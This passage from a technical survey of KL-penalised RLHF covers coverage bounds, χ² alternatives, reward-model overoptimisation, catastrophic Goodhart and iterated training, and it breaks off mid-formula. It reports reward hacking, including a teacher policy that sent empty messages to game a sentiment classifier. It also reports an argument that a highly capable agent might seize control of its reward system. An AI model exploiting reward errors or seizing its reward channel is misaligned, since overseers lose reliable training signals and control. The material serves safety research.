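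For a reward model, the appropriate limit on how often the policy gives a response is the square root of the response's reference probability, δ. If the response's score is wrong by an amount E, that error alone contributes E · sqrt(δ) to the root-mean-square error under the reference. If the policy gives the response with probability sqrt(δ), the expected error from it is also E · sqrt(δ), which is no more than could have been detected in the training data. If δ is one in a million and the policy gives the response 9.5% of the time, the expected error is 95 times E · sqrt(δ).

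A χ² limit protects variety no better than a KL limit. Russo notes that it strongly penalises moving probability to rare actions but only weakly penalises dropping common ones, so a policy can concentrate on a single well-supported action. Dropping the geometric proof in the earlier example gives a χ² divergence of 0.053, almost the same as the KL divergence.

### How much coverage online RLHF needs

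Song and colleagues give the most favourable theory of the KL penalty. They compare online RLHF with offline methods such as DPO, which has no separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for π* so that β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] serves as the reward, then fits the policy directly to a fixed set of comparisons. Song and colleagues call RLHF "online" because the policy generates new responses during training, even though the reward model and its comparisons stay fixed.

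"The Importance of Online Data: Understanding Preference Fine-tuning via Coverage" gives results that depend on the largest ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) that any response can have. It proves that DPO needs a bound C on this ratio for every policy, a condition called global coverage. For online RLHF, it is enough for the bound to hold for policies within a certain KL divergence of π_ref.

An example with three responses shows why DPO needs more coverage than an online method. Suppose π_ref generates only the first two. DPO's loss depends only on those two responses, so DPO can fit the comparisons well while moving probability to the third. If the implied reward is too low by 0.01 on both covered responses and β = 0.1, each has only e^(−0.1), or 90%, of its optimal probability, and the remaining 10% goes to a response that no labeler saw. The policy's reverse KL from π_ref is then infinite, because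 π_ref gives that response zero probability. An online method would sample the response during training and incur the KL penalty.

RLHF can't move that far if its reward model's scores are bounded. Song and colleagues assume that every score lies between −R′ and R′. The optimal policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference, which has no penalty, and its proxy reward can be at most 2R′ higher. So

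KL(π || π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

If the reward model's mean squared error under π_ref is at most ε, the policy's shortfall on the true penalised objective is at most a constant times C · sqrt(ε). Here C is the largest ratio of a policy's probability for a response to π_ref's, over all policies within a fixed KL divergence of π_ref.

The size of C weakens the guarantee. With scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.05, the KL limit is 40 nats. There are so many possible 48-token strings that the reference must give at least one of them a probability below 10⁻²²⁵. A policy within the KL limit could still give that string nearly 8% of its probability. If all policies are allowed, the local version of C is therefore only about 13 times smaller than the global one, and both are far too large for the guarantee to be useful.

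Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL can permit exponentially large ratios, and they assume that C is reasonably small. That assumption can be realistic only if the possible policies are far fewer than all distributions over strings. It isn't absurd, because a real network can't change the probability of one string without affecting many similar ones, but nobody can verify it from the KL alone.

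The theory's claim that an online penalty controls divergence better than DPO's implicit one does not depend on this assumption. Song and colleagues tested the claim with HyPO, which adds a KL penalty on the policy's own samples to the DPO loss and needs no new labels. On the Reddit summarisation data, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO reduced the final divergence from DPO's 69 nats to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. HyPO still did worse than fully online RLHF, which they take as a sign that their theory may not explain all the benefits of online RLHF.

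### Replacing KL with χ²

The opposite position comes from Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They argue that KL is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in a learned reward, and that the fault lies partly in the algorithm and not only in the data. The two positions rest on different assumptions and promise different things:

| | Song and colleagues, for online RLHF | Huang and colleagues, for χPO |
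|---|---|---|
| Source of the compared responses | π_ref | π_ref, with two independent samples per prompt |
| Human preferences | Bradley–Terry, bounded true reward | Bradley–Terry, bounded true reward |
| Learned reward | Accurate on average under π_ref, with bounded scores | The set of possible policies includes the optimum, and the rewards they imply have a bounded range |
| Coverage | Bounded ratios for every policy within KL 2R′/β | Small χ² for the policy chosen as the standard of comparison |
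| Guarantee | Near-optimal on the penalised objective | True reward close to that of the comparison policy |

The main difference is in the coverage row. Huang and colleagues want a guarantee that the trained policy will be about as good as any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. This is called single-policy concentrability. Song and colleagues conjecture that RLHF with a KL penalty cannot achieve it, for the same reason that Huang and colleagues give. The two papers, which share an author, Wen Sun, are therefore compatible. Song and colleagues show that applying the KL penalty to the policy's own samples is better than applying it only to a fixed dataset, and Huang and colleagues show that KL is still the wrong penalty.

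Their method, χ²-preference optimisation or χPO, makes one main change to DPO. Where DPO uses log w, with w = π(y)/π_ref(y), χPO uses w + log w. With unlimited data it would reach the policy that maximises

E_π[r*(y)] − β [ ½ χ²(π || π_ref) + KL(π || π_ref) ].

Under χPO, the optimal ratio w satisfies w + log w = (r*(y) − Z)/β, where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. When w is large, it grows roughly in proportion to the reward, while under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, χPO limits w to a value on the order of 21, whereas a KL penalty allows up to 485 million.

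A χ² penalty controls reward-model error better than a KL penalty does, but on its own it can give exactly zero probability to responses that the reference produces, so it doesn't preserve the reference's support. This would break the DPO-style derivation, which is why the KL term is included.

In the running example, the KL target at β = 0.2 gives 14.6% of the probability to C, the best response, and 4.9% to D, the worthless one. For the same proxy reward, the χPO target at β = 0.1 gives C almost the same share, 14.7%, but gives D only 0.7%. At β = 0.01, the KL target gives D almost all the probability, while the χPO target gives D 7.5% and C 69%.

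Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the KL penalty fails at every value of β. The dataset has n comparisons, and the reference model gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time. Two other responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each have probability 1/(2n). A fourth response, also worth 0, has the remaining probability. If every comparison concerns this prompt and n = 1,000, about 13% of datasets contain neither of the two rare responses. The data then give no evidence of which of the two is better, so the reward model may rank them wrongly.

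On this prompt alone, a large enough β makes the KL-penalised policy choose the safe response most of the time. The full proof adds a second prompt, on which one response is slightly better than the rest and the reward model scores it correctly. Suppose the margin is 0.1 and the reference gives the better response half the time. With χPO's penalty at β = 0.03, the target policy gives the better response 87% of the time on the second prompt and the safe response 99% of the time on the first. A KL penalty needs β ≈ 0.054 to match the 87%, and at that value the policy gives the worthless response on the first prompt 92% of the time. The same β has to let the policy respond to small, well-supported reward differences and keep it cautious about large, unsupported ones. These requirements conflict under a KL penalty because the policy's probabilities depend exponentially on reward.

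χPO needs roughly (1 + χ²) · log|Π| / ε² comparisons to come within ε of a comparison policy, where χ² is that policy's divergence from π_ref and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The best β depends on quantities that a developer can't observe, and the estimate omits constants that grow exponentially with the range of the true reward. Huang and colleagues attribute this growth to the Bradley–Terry model. They also prove that no algorithm can achieve this kind of guarantee for arbitrary preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

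Their experiments used the Reddit summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge. The win rates were:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference at the usual setting (first row) is within the noise of three random seeds. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates bad settings. Part of that advantage comes from a stronger penalty at the same β, since its policies also ended much closer to the reference in KL. The experiment doesn't show that χPO would beat a DPO policy with the same KL divergence, and it doesn't test online RLHF.

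Bakshi and Bose found a similar pattern in robot planning. When they used 100 ranked pairs of plans to set the strength of a χ² penalty, the planner kept 86–94% of the imitation-trained policy's return on two tasks. This was the safest method they tried, but it limited search even where more would have helped.

### Collecting comparisons from the current policy

All these bounds treat the source of the comparisons as fixed. If labelers also compare responses from the current policy, the reliable range can move with that policy. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse a version of DPO that works in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, an annotator labels them, and DPO fits a new policy to that batch.

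The first batch comes from the SFT model and may cover the target distribution poorly, but if it is large enough, it moves the policy closer to the target. The new policy produces the target's important responses more often, so the next batch is more informative and the next error is smaller. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle. Their measure of coverage compares how much the features of responses vary under the target and under the sampling policy, and it can be far smaller than the largest probability ratio. Its worst-case value is e^(2r), where r is the distance between the two policies' parameters. Reducing r from 5 to 1 lowers that value from about 22,000 to 7.4.

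To reach an error of ε, the on-policy method needs about C · ln(1/ε) comparisons, where C is the initial coverage measure. Any method limited to comparisons from the SFT model needs at least on the order of C/ε² in the worst case. At ε = 0.01, the factor multiplying C is about 4.6 for the on-policy method and 10,000 for the other methods. The on-policy rate can't hold as ε keeps shrinking, because noisy labels require on the order of 1/ε² comparisons even when coverage is perfect. The rate makes most sense while poor coverage is the main obstacle.

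The proof also assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a simple class of policies that contains the target, and an annotator whose labels follow the true preference probabilities in every round. The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. Collecting human labels after every update is slow and expensive, so developers often use an AI annotator. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that training repeatedly on one annotator's judgments can lead to overfitting.

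Ordinary RLHF with PPO doesn't benefit from this principle. Its policy also generates new responses throughout training, but a frozen reward model scores them, so they add no new information about human preferences. In the method that Kim and colleagues study, the SFT model remains the anchor in every round's loss, but labelers compare responses from the current policy. The reward information therefore stays accurate near the policy, even after the policy has moved far from the anchor.

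## How the anchor fails as the reward model drifts

A reward model can become less reliable in three ways. The policy can move away from the responses that labelers compared while the reward model stays fixed. Developers can retrain or replace the reward model between rounds of training, which removes some errors and may introduce others. The prompts users send, or the preferences the reward is meant to reflect, can change after labeling ends. Anchoring the policy to a frozen SFT model has a different effect in each case, but it never corrects a wrong score, because the KL penalty depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to a response.

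### A fixed reward model

In the running example, the reward model always gives D, a worthless response, a score of 1.5. The SFT model produces D once in a thousand samples. As β falls, the target distribution π* changes like this:

| | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | KL(π* \|\| π_ref), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.711 | 0.729 | 0 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.716 | 0.732 | 0.006 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.754 | 0.710 | 0.16 |
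| β = 0.1 | 1.281 | 0.217 | 4.4 |

The proxy reward rises from row to row, and the support never changes. The true reward peaks near β = 0.46, where the divergence is still below 0.01 nats, and drops below the reference model's at about β = 0.29. Past the peak, the true reward falls while the proxy reward still rises, which is called *overoptimisation*.

A strong enough penalty prevents the damage here, but only by keeping the policy close to its starting point. Always giving C would raise the true reward from 0.729 to 1, and the best β achieves about 1% of that improvement. A developer who saw only the proxy reward and the divergence would have no reason to stop at that β, since the proxy reward keeps improving beyond it and 4.4 nats is an ordinary divergence.

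### How true reward rises and falls in language models

Finding the peak in a real training run requires many measurements of the true reward, and human judgments are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with a large "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project, and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held out a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised policies against the proxies, starting from SFT models.

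The gold reward rose at first and later fell. Let d be the square root of KL(π || π_init), where π_init is the SFT model, and let R be the gain in gold reward. The curves that fitted best were

R = d (a − b d) for best-of-N sampling, and

R = d (a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here a describes the early gain and b the later decline. (The paper calls them α and β, but this β is not the KL coefficient.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it then held up to about 10 nats, or 60,000 samples per prompt. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

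Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls back to the SFT model's level when d is e times as large. Since KL is the square of d, a policy with about 7.4 times the best KL divergence is no better than the SFT model. For best-of-N sampling, the factor is 4. Neither factor depends on the reward model, but the location of the peak does. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold reward peaked higher and at a larger divergence. Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat chance. The size of the policy mattered less, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

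Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one and varied its strength, it raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not change the gold reward. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, in that it determined the divergence at which training ended.

The formula for π* makes this less surprising. The policy π* has the highest proxy reward of all policies with the same KL divergence from the reference, so a penalty that works as intended yields more proxy reward per nat, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the extra proxy reward is true reward.

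Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, so even the policies trained without a KL penalty drifted more slowly than they might have. The gold reward model is only a model of people's choices, so the experiment does not measure any gap between those choices and what people want.

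Later research confirmed the rise and fall more firmly than the exact formula. With the same gold-reward design, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that true reward improves at first and then often gets worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the analysis to methods such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of gold reward. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d fitted them about as well as the formula did.

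### How much divergence the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data changes the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true reward of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses suit a given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, no policy can improve on the reference by more than

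σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The best of m independent normal draws is typically about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. A budget of K nats lets a policy pick the best of about e^K responses, which gives the first limit. The second limit comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of which suit the prompt, and a policy can't choose well among responses that nobody has compared. The useful KL budget is therefore about log(pM), and doubling the number of comparisons adds only 0.69 nats to it.

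In this model, a policy that exceeds the useful budget stops improving but doesn't get worse, because the proxy reward is the best possible estimate from the data. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured requires a reward model with errors that further optimisation can exploit.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, and increased M from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold reward grew roughly with √(log M). For the smallest proxy under best-of-N sampling, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy, so the evidence is stronger for very slow growth than for the square root. Instead of training policies, the team selected or reweighted samples from the reference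 model. This approximates π* but leaves out anything that can go wrong while training a policy to reach it.

If the rule carries over to trained policies, a β that suits one reward model may be much too small for another trained on less data. A developer who copies β from a larger project applies the same penalty per nat of KL divergence, but with a reward model whose scores are less reliable.

### Errors that a small divergence can exploit

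*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a kind of reward error that makes the KL penalty fail even at tiny divergences. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper writes the proxy reward U as the sum of the true reward V and an error X. Whether the penalty fails in this way depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. A power law such as x⁻³ is heavy-tailed, and a normal distribution is light-tailed.

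Suppose the proxy reward of the reference model's responses is heavy-tailed with a finite mean. Then for any KL limit above zero and any level of reward, some policy within the limit has an average proxy reward above that level. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference model's value as the KL divergence approaches zero. So a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no gain in true reward.

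The proof takes all responses that score above some high threshold t and raises their combined probability to c/t, for a fixed number c. Each of these responses is worth more than t, so the average proxy reward rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) · log( 1 / P(U > t) ),

where P(U > t) is the probability of scoring above t under the reference. With an exponential tail, the logarithm is t, so the divergence stays near c however high the threshold. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, and the divergence shrinks towards zero. Adding at least 10 points to the average, for instance, requires these divergences:

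| Threshold t | Share of responses above t after the change | KL if P(U > t) = t⁻³ | KL if P(U > t) = e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

In the heavy-tailed column, the policy behaves like the SFT model 99.999% of the time and gets its reward from one response in 100,000. The average of exp(r/β) under the reference is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum and the target distribution π* doesn't exist.

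The theorem needs few other assumptions. Each token must extend the text, and the reward must depend only on the finished response, both of which hold in ordinary RLHF. But it proves only that these policies exist. With an ordinary KL penalty, Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely raise both the reward and the divergence without limit, which might still improve the true reward. They do consider catastrophic Goodhart likely in several other arrangements, such as when the divergence is capped or β adjusts to reach a target divergence, as in Ziegler and colleagues' controller. They think that once the proxy reward is large, it rises most under such a limit when the policy's rare exploits become more extreme and its other responses get worse.

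If the error X and the true reward V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. The policy's weighting term, exp((V + X)/β), is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β). Because X and V are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the policy favours high true reward exactly as it would with a perfect reward model.

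Kwa and colleagues then tested whether two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and Starling 7B-alpha, have heavy-tailed scores. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Since samples rarely include extreme cases, the team also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The highest-scoring one they found was so improbable under the Llama model that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

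These results are reassuring about those two reward models, with some reservations. The measurements are of total scores, while the theorem depends on the errors within them. A sample of 16,000 is also too small to show what happens with one-in-a-billion outputs, which are the source of the reward in the first row of the table. And the search covered a tiny part of all possible text.

The light-tailed result seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, whose policies got worse. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those experiments were probably not independent of the true reward, so the responses with the most inflated scores were also bad. The same is true in the running example, where the worst response has the largest error even though all scores lie between 0.7 and 1.5 and nothing is heavy-tailed. Capping the reward or otherwise making its tail light rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but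 ordinary overoptimisation can still occur.

### Simple behaviour in unfamiliar situations

The SFT model may also be a less reliable anchor than its training suggests. Staying close to it is reassuring only if it behaves like the people it imitates. Imitation training makes KL(π_demo || π_ref) small, where π_demo is the demonstrators' behaviour, and the penalty keeps KL(π || π_ref) small. Neither limits KL(π || π_demo), the divergence one would want to control.

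Suppose the demonstrators never take a certain action and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. The divergence that the imitator's training minimizes is then only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly incurs no KL penalty, although its divergence from the demonstrators is infinite. The penalty rises to only 4.6 nats if the policy takes that action every time.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this leftover probability is largest where it is most dangerous, in situations unlike any in the demonstrations. Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the demonstrator, and gives a program half as much initial weight for each extra bit of length. This is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that no computer can carry out exactly. The proof goes as follows:

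1. Take any hypothesis about the demonstrator, and an event that has never happened so far. Construct a twin hypothesis that makes identical predictions until the event happens and afterwards predicts behaviour that gets nearly the maximum reward.
2. The twin's program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. These extra bits have to describe the event, the reward and a procedure for finding high-reward actions. The twin therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
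3. Because the event hasn't happened, the two hypotheses have predicted all the data equally well, and no amount of past data can separate them.
4. When the event does happen, at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the imitator's probability follows the reward-seeking behaviour. A policy that behaves this way from then on has a total divergence of at most Δ bits from the imitator, or 0.69Δ nats.

Δ is small if the event and the reward are simple to describe. It doesn't depend on how long the policy keeps behaving this way or how carefully the demonstrators avoided such behaviour. More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't yet occurred, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly.

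The argument matters for safety if near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because the surest way to get it is to take control of the system that assigns it. Cohen and colleagues assume this is plausible for very capable agents, but their theorem doesn't prove it.

They also ran an experiment with a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, that had not been fine-tuned for chat. One copy played a student in a conversation, and another, trained by reinforcement learning, played the teacher. A fixed sentiment classifier set the reward by scoring how positive the student's replies were, from 0 to 1, so the reward was not a model of human preferences about teaching. The team first tried an ordinary KL penalty, but it either became negligible once the policy discovered a high-reward strategy or was too strong for learning to begin. They then built a hard limit into the policy that kept the teacher's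 divergence over a whole conversation from exceeding 10 or 20 nats.

The trained teachers learned to send empty messages. These tended to get empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral, worth 0.5. When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher used most of it near the beginning to start this pattern. Continuing the pattern then added almost no divergence, since Mixtral assigns high probability to a simple pattern continuing. With 10 nats, the same thing happened less reliably. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it judged the untrained model's better than the 10-nat teachers' 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat teachers' 89% of the time.

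Confining a policy to behaviour that has probability p under the reference gives a KL divergence of −log p, so a limit of 10 nats allows behaviour that occurs once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the policy was further from real human conversation than from the reference model. When the conversations were longer but the total limit was the same, empty messages were about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A policy can therefore change its behaviour completely while its average divergence per token stays small, provided that the total limit is large enough for it to switch once. These limits are not unusually large, since one of the summarisation policies moved 19 nats.

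The experiment supports only part of the theory. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that silence was simple for reasons other than earning the maximum reward, so the experiment does not test the claimed link between high reward and simplicity. Their ideal imitator is also far from any existing network, and a reward model trained on human comparisons might well have given silence a low score. The safest reading is that strange but simple behaviour can add little KL divergence, and that a reward that favours such behaviour can make it common.

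Replacing KL with another measure of distance won't necessarily help. Cohen and colleagues show that limiting total variation distance would be worse than using KL. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Under such a limit, the optimal policy would raise the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even if the anchor imitated the demonstrators perfectly.

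Their proposal replaces the anchor with a "pessimistic" imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it. If the true description of the demonstrators is among those hypotheses, the imitator never overestimates the probability of an action, and any policy within b nats of it is also within b nats of the demonstrators. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks a person for help. Nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator at scale, and if the hypotheses differ widely, it may ask for help most of the time.

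### Retraining the reward model between rounds

Developers can instead keep the reward model up to date. In iterated RLHF, they collect comparisons of the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model and optimise the policy again. If the anchor stays fixed, the new target distribution reweights the SFT model's probabilities by the new scores alone. Suppose that new comparisons in the running example correct every score. At β = 0.1, the target then gives C 69% of the probability and D about one part in three million, and the average true reward is 0.907 instead of 0.217. With a fixed anchor, earlier mistakes therefore don't affect the new optimum, as they would if the previous round's policy became the reference, although training may not reach that optimum.

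Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict what iteration would do. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and a and b stay the same in every round, the total gain is

R = d ( a − b log d + b log k ).

If every round stops at its own peak, k rounds give k times the gain of one round. They expected this to fail beyond some number of rounds but did not test it.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 million or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In each round, the gold model labelled pairs of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions.

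Overoptimisation became milder with each round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below its starting level once the divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, the score stayed positive even at high divergences when each round restarted from the SFT model. The improvements were small after the third round, though, and some overoptimisation remained in every version.

Wolf and colleagues varied how information passed from one round to the next. Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. By the last round, the reward model also had four times as much data, so the benefit didn't come only from variety. Training on just the latest 1,000 comparisons still did much better than the first round, which suggests that fresh comparisons help even without a larger dataset. Averaging the scores or weights of successive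 reward models was not clearly better than using the newest one, at least with the smaller models.

Restarting each round from the SFT model was also the most robust choice of starting policy. When the team continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even though the reward model was being retrained. The team attributes this to the policy's falling entropy, which left little variety for later training to work with. Starting from a weighted average of the previous policy's weights and those it had started from gave steady progress, but could not recover the worst runs.

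These results are a strong argument for returning to the SFT model, but not for penalising distance from it. Wolf and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.0001, which made the penalty almost negligible, since a divergence of 200 nats lowered the reward by only 0.02 points. The SFT model helped as a starting point, because each restart recovered the variety that the previous round had lost. The best version doesn't directly test Gao and colleagues' prediction, because with restarts the distances covered in different rounds don't add up. The version that continued from the last policy is closer to their assumptions, and it got worse instead of accumulating gains.

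The experiment used small models and a fixed gold reward model in place of human labelers. Real labelers disagree, and a new group may judge differently from the last. Restarting also means that each round has to relearn whatever was good about the previous policy. Some methods for training image generators avoid this by moving the reference along with the policy, which allows the policy to drift. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second penalty towards the fixed pretrained model to limit that drift.

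### New prompts and new preferences

A reward model can also become unreliable while the policy remains identical to the SFT model. If users send a different mix of prompts from the mix in the labelers' comparisons, the reward model has to score unfamiliar text.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, separate this effect from the policy's own movement. They start from the χ² bound, in which a coverage factor multiplies the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training data. They show that this factor is at most the product of two others. One measures how far the policy has moved from the policies that wrote the compared responses, on the worst prompt. The other depends only on the prompts:

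C_prompt = √( E[ ( ρ(x) / ρ_label(x) )² ] ),

where ρ(x) is how often users send prompt x, ρ_label(x) is how often it appeared in the comparisons, and the average is over the labelled prompts.

Suppose programming questions made up 1% of the labelled prompts but now make up half of what users ask, while the mix within programming prompts and within other prompts is unchanged. C_prompt is then about 5, so the bound on the reward model's error is five times as high before the policy has moved. No value of β can reduce this factor. If the policy's movement contributes a factor of 10, the combined bound is 50 times the original error. The remedy is to collect comparisons on the prompts people now send, ideally between responses from the current policy.

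Tang and colleagues also analyse clipping, a common change to the penalty. Developers often clip log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] to stay between −τ and τ, because a few responses can have extreme log ratios that make training unstable. For a given policy, the difference between the objective that a developer measures and the true one is then at most the sum of the sampling error from using a limited number of prompts and responses, the reward error just described, and β times the average amount that clipping removes from the penalty. Only the sampling error shrinks as the developer evaluates more prompts.

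A lower τ makes the measurement less noisy but distorts the penalty more. In their analysis, the best threshold clips a fraction of responses that depends on the amount of data. For 1,000 prompts with four responses each and 95% confidence, that fraction is about 14%. This rule balances measurement errors, but its drawback as an anchor is that it clips the responses whose probability has changed most. In the running example at β = 0.1, D's log ratio is 6.6, so its full penalty is 0.66 points. With τ = 3, the penalty stops at 0.3, and making D more common would not increase D's own penalty.

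Changed preferences are harder to handle, because no comparison of probabilities can detect them. Suppose that people come to dislike A in the running example, so that its true reward falls from 0.7 to 0.2. The SFT model gives A 60% of the time, so its average true reward drops from 0.729 to 0.429 even though the divergence is zero. A larger β only holds the policy closer to the SFT model, which still reflects the old preferences.

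Retraining the reward model on the new preferences helps, but the KL penalty still pulls the policy toward the old reference model. Even with perfectly corrected scores for all four responses, the target gives A 46% of the time at β = 1, and 6% at β = 0.2. A penalty strong enough to limit the damage from a faulty reward model also limits how far the policy moves in response to an accurate one. Collecting new demonstrations and training a new SFT model would remove this conflict, but it would mean starting again.

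## Loss of coverage during training, and resetting the reference

Training should end at the target distribution π*, but the policy has to learn from responses it samples itself and may not get there even when the reward is exactly right. If a good response becomes rare during training, it stops appearing in the samples, and training loses the signal that would make it more likely again. Moving the reference policy during training can prevent this by making the target easier to reach, which helps only if the target is good.

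### How the best response can lose ground

Take an invented prompt. The base model gives the best response, worth 1 point, 10% of the time, and a decent response, worth 0.9, half the time. The remaining 40% is spread over thousands of useless responses worth nothing, so the average reward is 0.55. Suppose the policy has one adjustable score for each response, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Plain policy gradient (REINFORCE) then changes the score of response y by

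α π(y) [ r(y) − J(π) ],

where α is the learning rate and J(π) is the average reward. With α = 0.2, the best response's score rises by 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.009, and the decent response's score rises by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.035. The decent response gets the larger push because it is five times as common.

After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, the best response has fallen from 10% to 9.9%, while the average reward has risen to 0.557. The reward rose because useless responses lost probability, nearly all of which went to the decent one.

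This doesn't happen in the formula for π*, which multiplies each probability by exp(r/β) regardless of how common the response is. At β = 1, π* gives the best response 14.3% of the time. The best response loses probability only because the gradient weights each response's update by its current probability.

The same weighting makes recovery slow. Suppose the useless responses have disappeared, the best response has a probability of one in a million, and the decent one has the rest. The best response needs about 1/(2αΔp) steps to become common again, where p is its probability and Δ is its advantage of 0.1 points. That is 25 million steps, even with exact gradients. With real samples, a batch of 1,000 responses would contain the best one about once in a thousand steps.

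### The coverage-collapse theorem

The first loss is small in the example. Huang and colleagues, whose 2026 paper defines response coverage as the expected number of samples needed to see an optimal response, construct problems in which this loss becomes extreme. For any target shortfall ε up to 1/64, they prove that there is a problem with one prompt, rewards of at most 1, and a base model whose coverage C_base is at most 6, so it gives an optimal response at least one time in six. The policy has a separate score for each response, as above. REINFORCE follows the exact gradient, with any KL coefficient β ≥ 0 towards the base model and any learning rate α up to 1/5.

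If the policy stays within ε of the best possible reward from step T onwards, then at some earlier step t

C_{π_t} = exp( Θ(1/√ε) ) and T = Ω( C_{π_t} / (α√ε) ).

Θ means "in proportion to" and Ω means "at least in proportion to", both up to unstated constants. So before the policy becomes nearly optimal, the optimal response becomes exponentially rare, and the time needed to recover is proportional to that rarity. If the constants were all one, the policy's coverage would reach about 22,000 at ε = 0.01 and about 5 × 10¹³ at ε = 0.001. The average reward rises while the optimal response's probability falls, so a developer watching the reward would see steady progress followed by a long plateau.

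On the same problem, best-of-N sampling with 26 responses from the base model finds an optimal response at least 99% of the time.

A plateau like this is easy to mistake for convergence. Theorists usually show that policy gradient works with an inequality of the form

J* − J(π) ≤ c · max_y [ π_opt(y) / π(y) ] · ‖∇J(π)‖,

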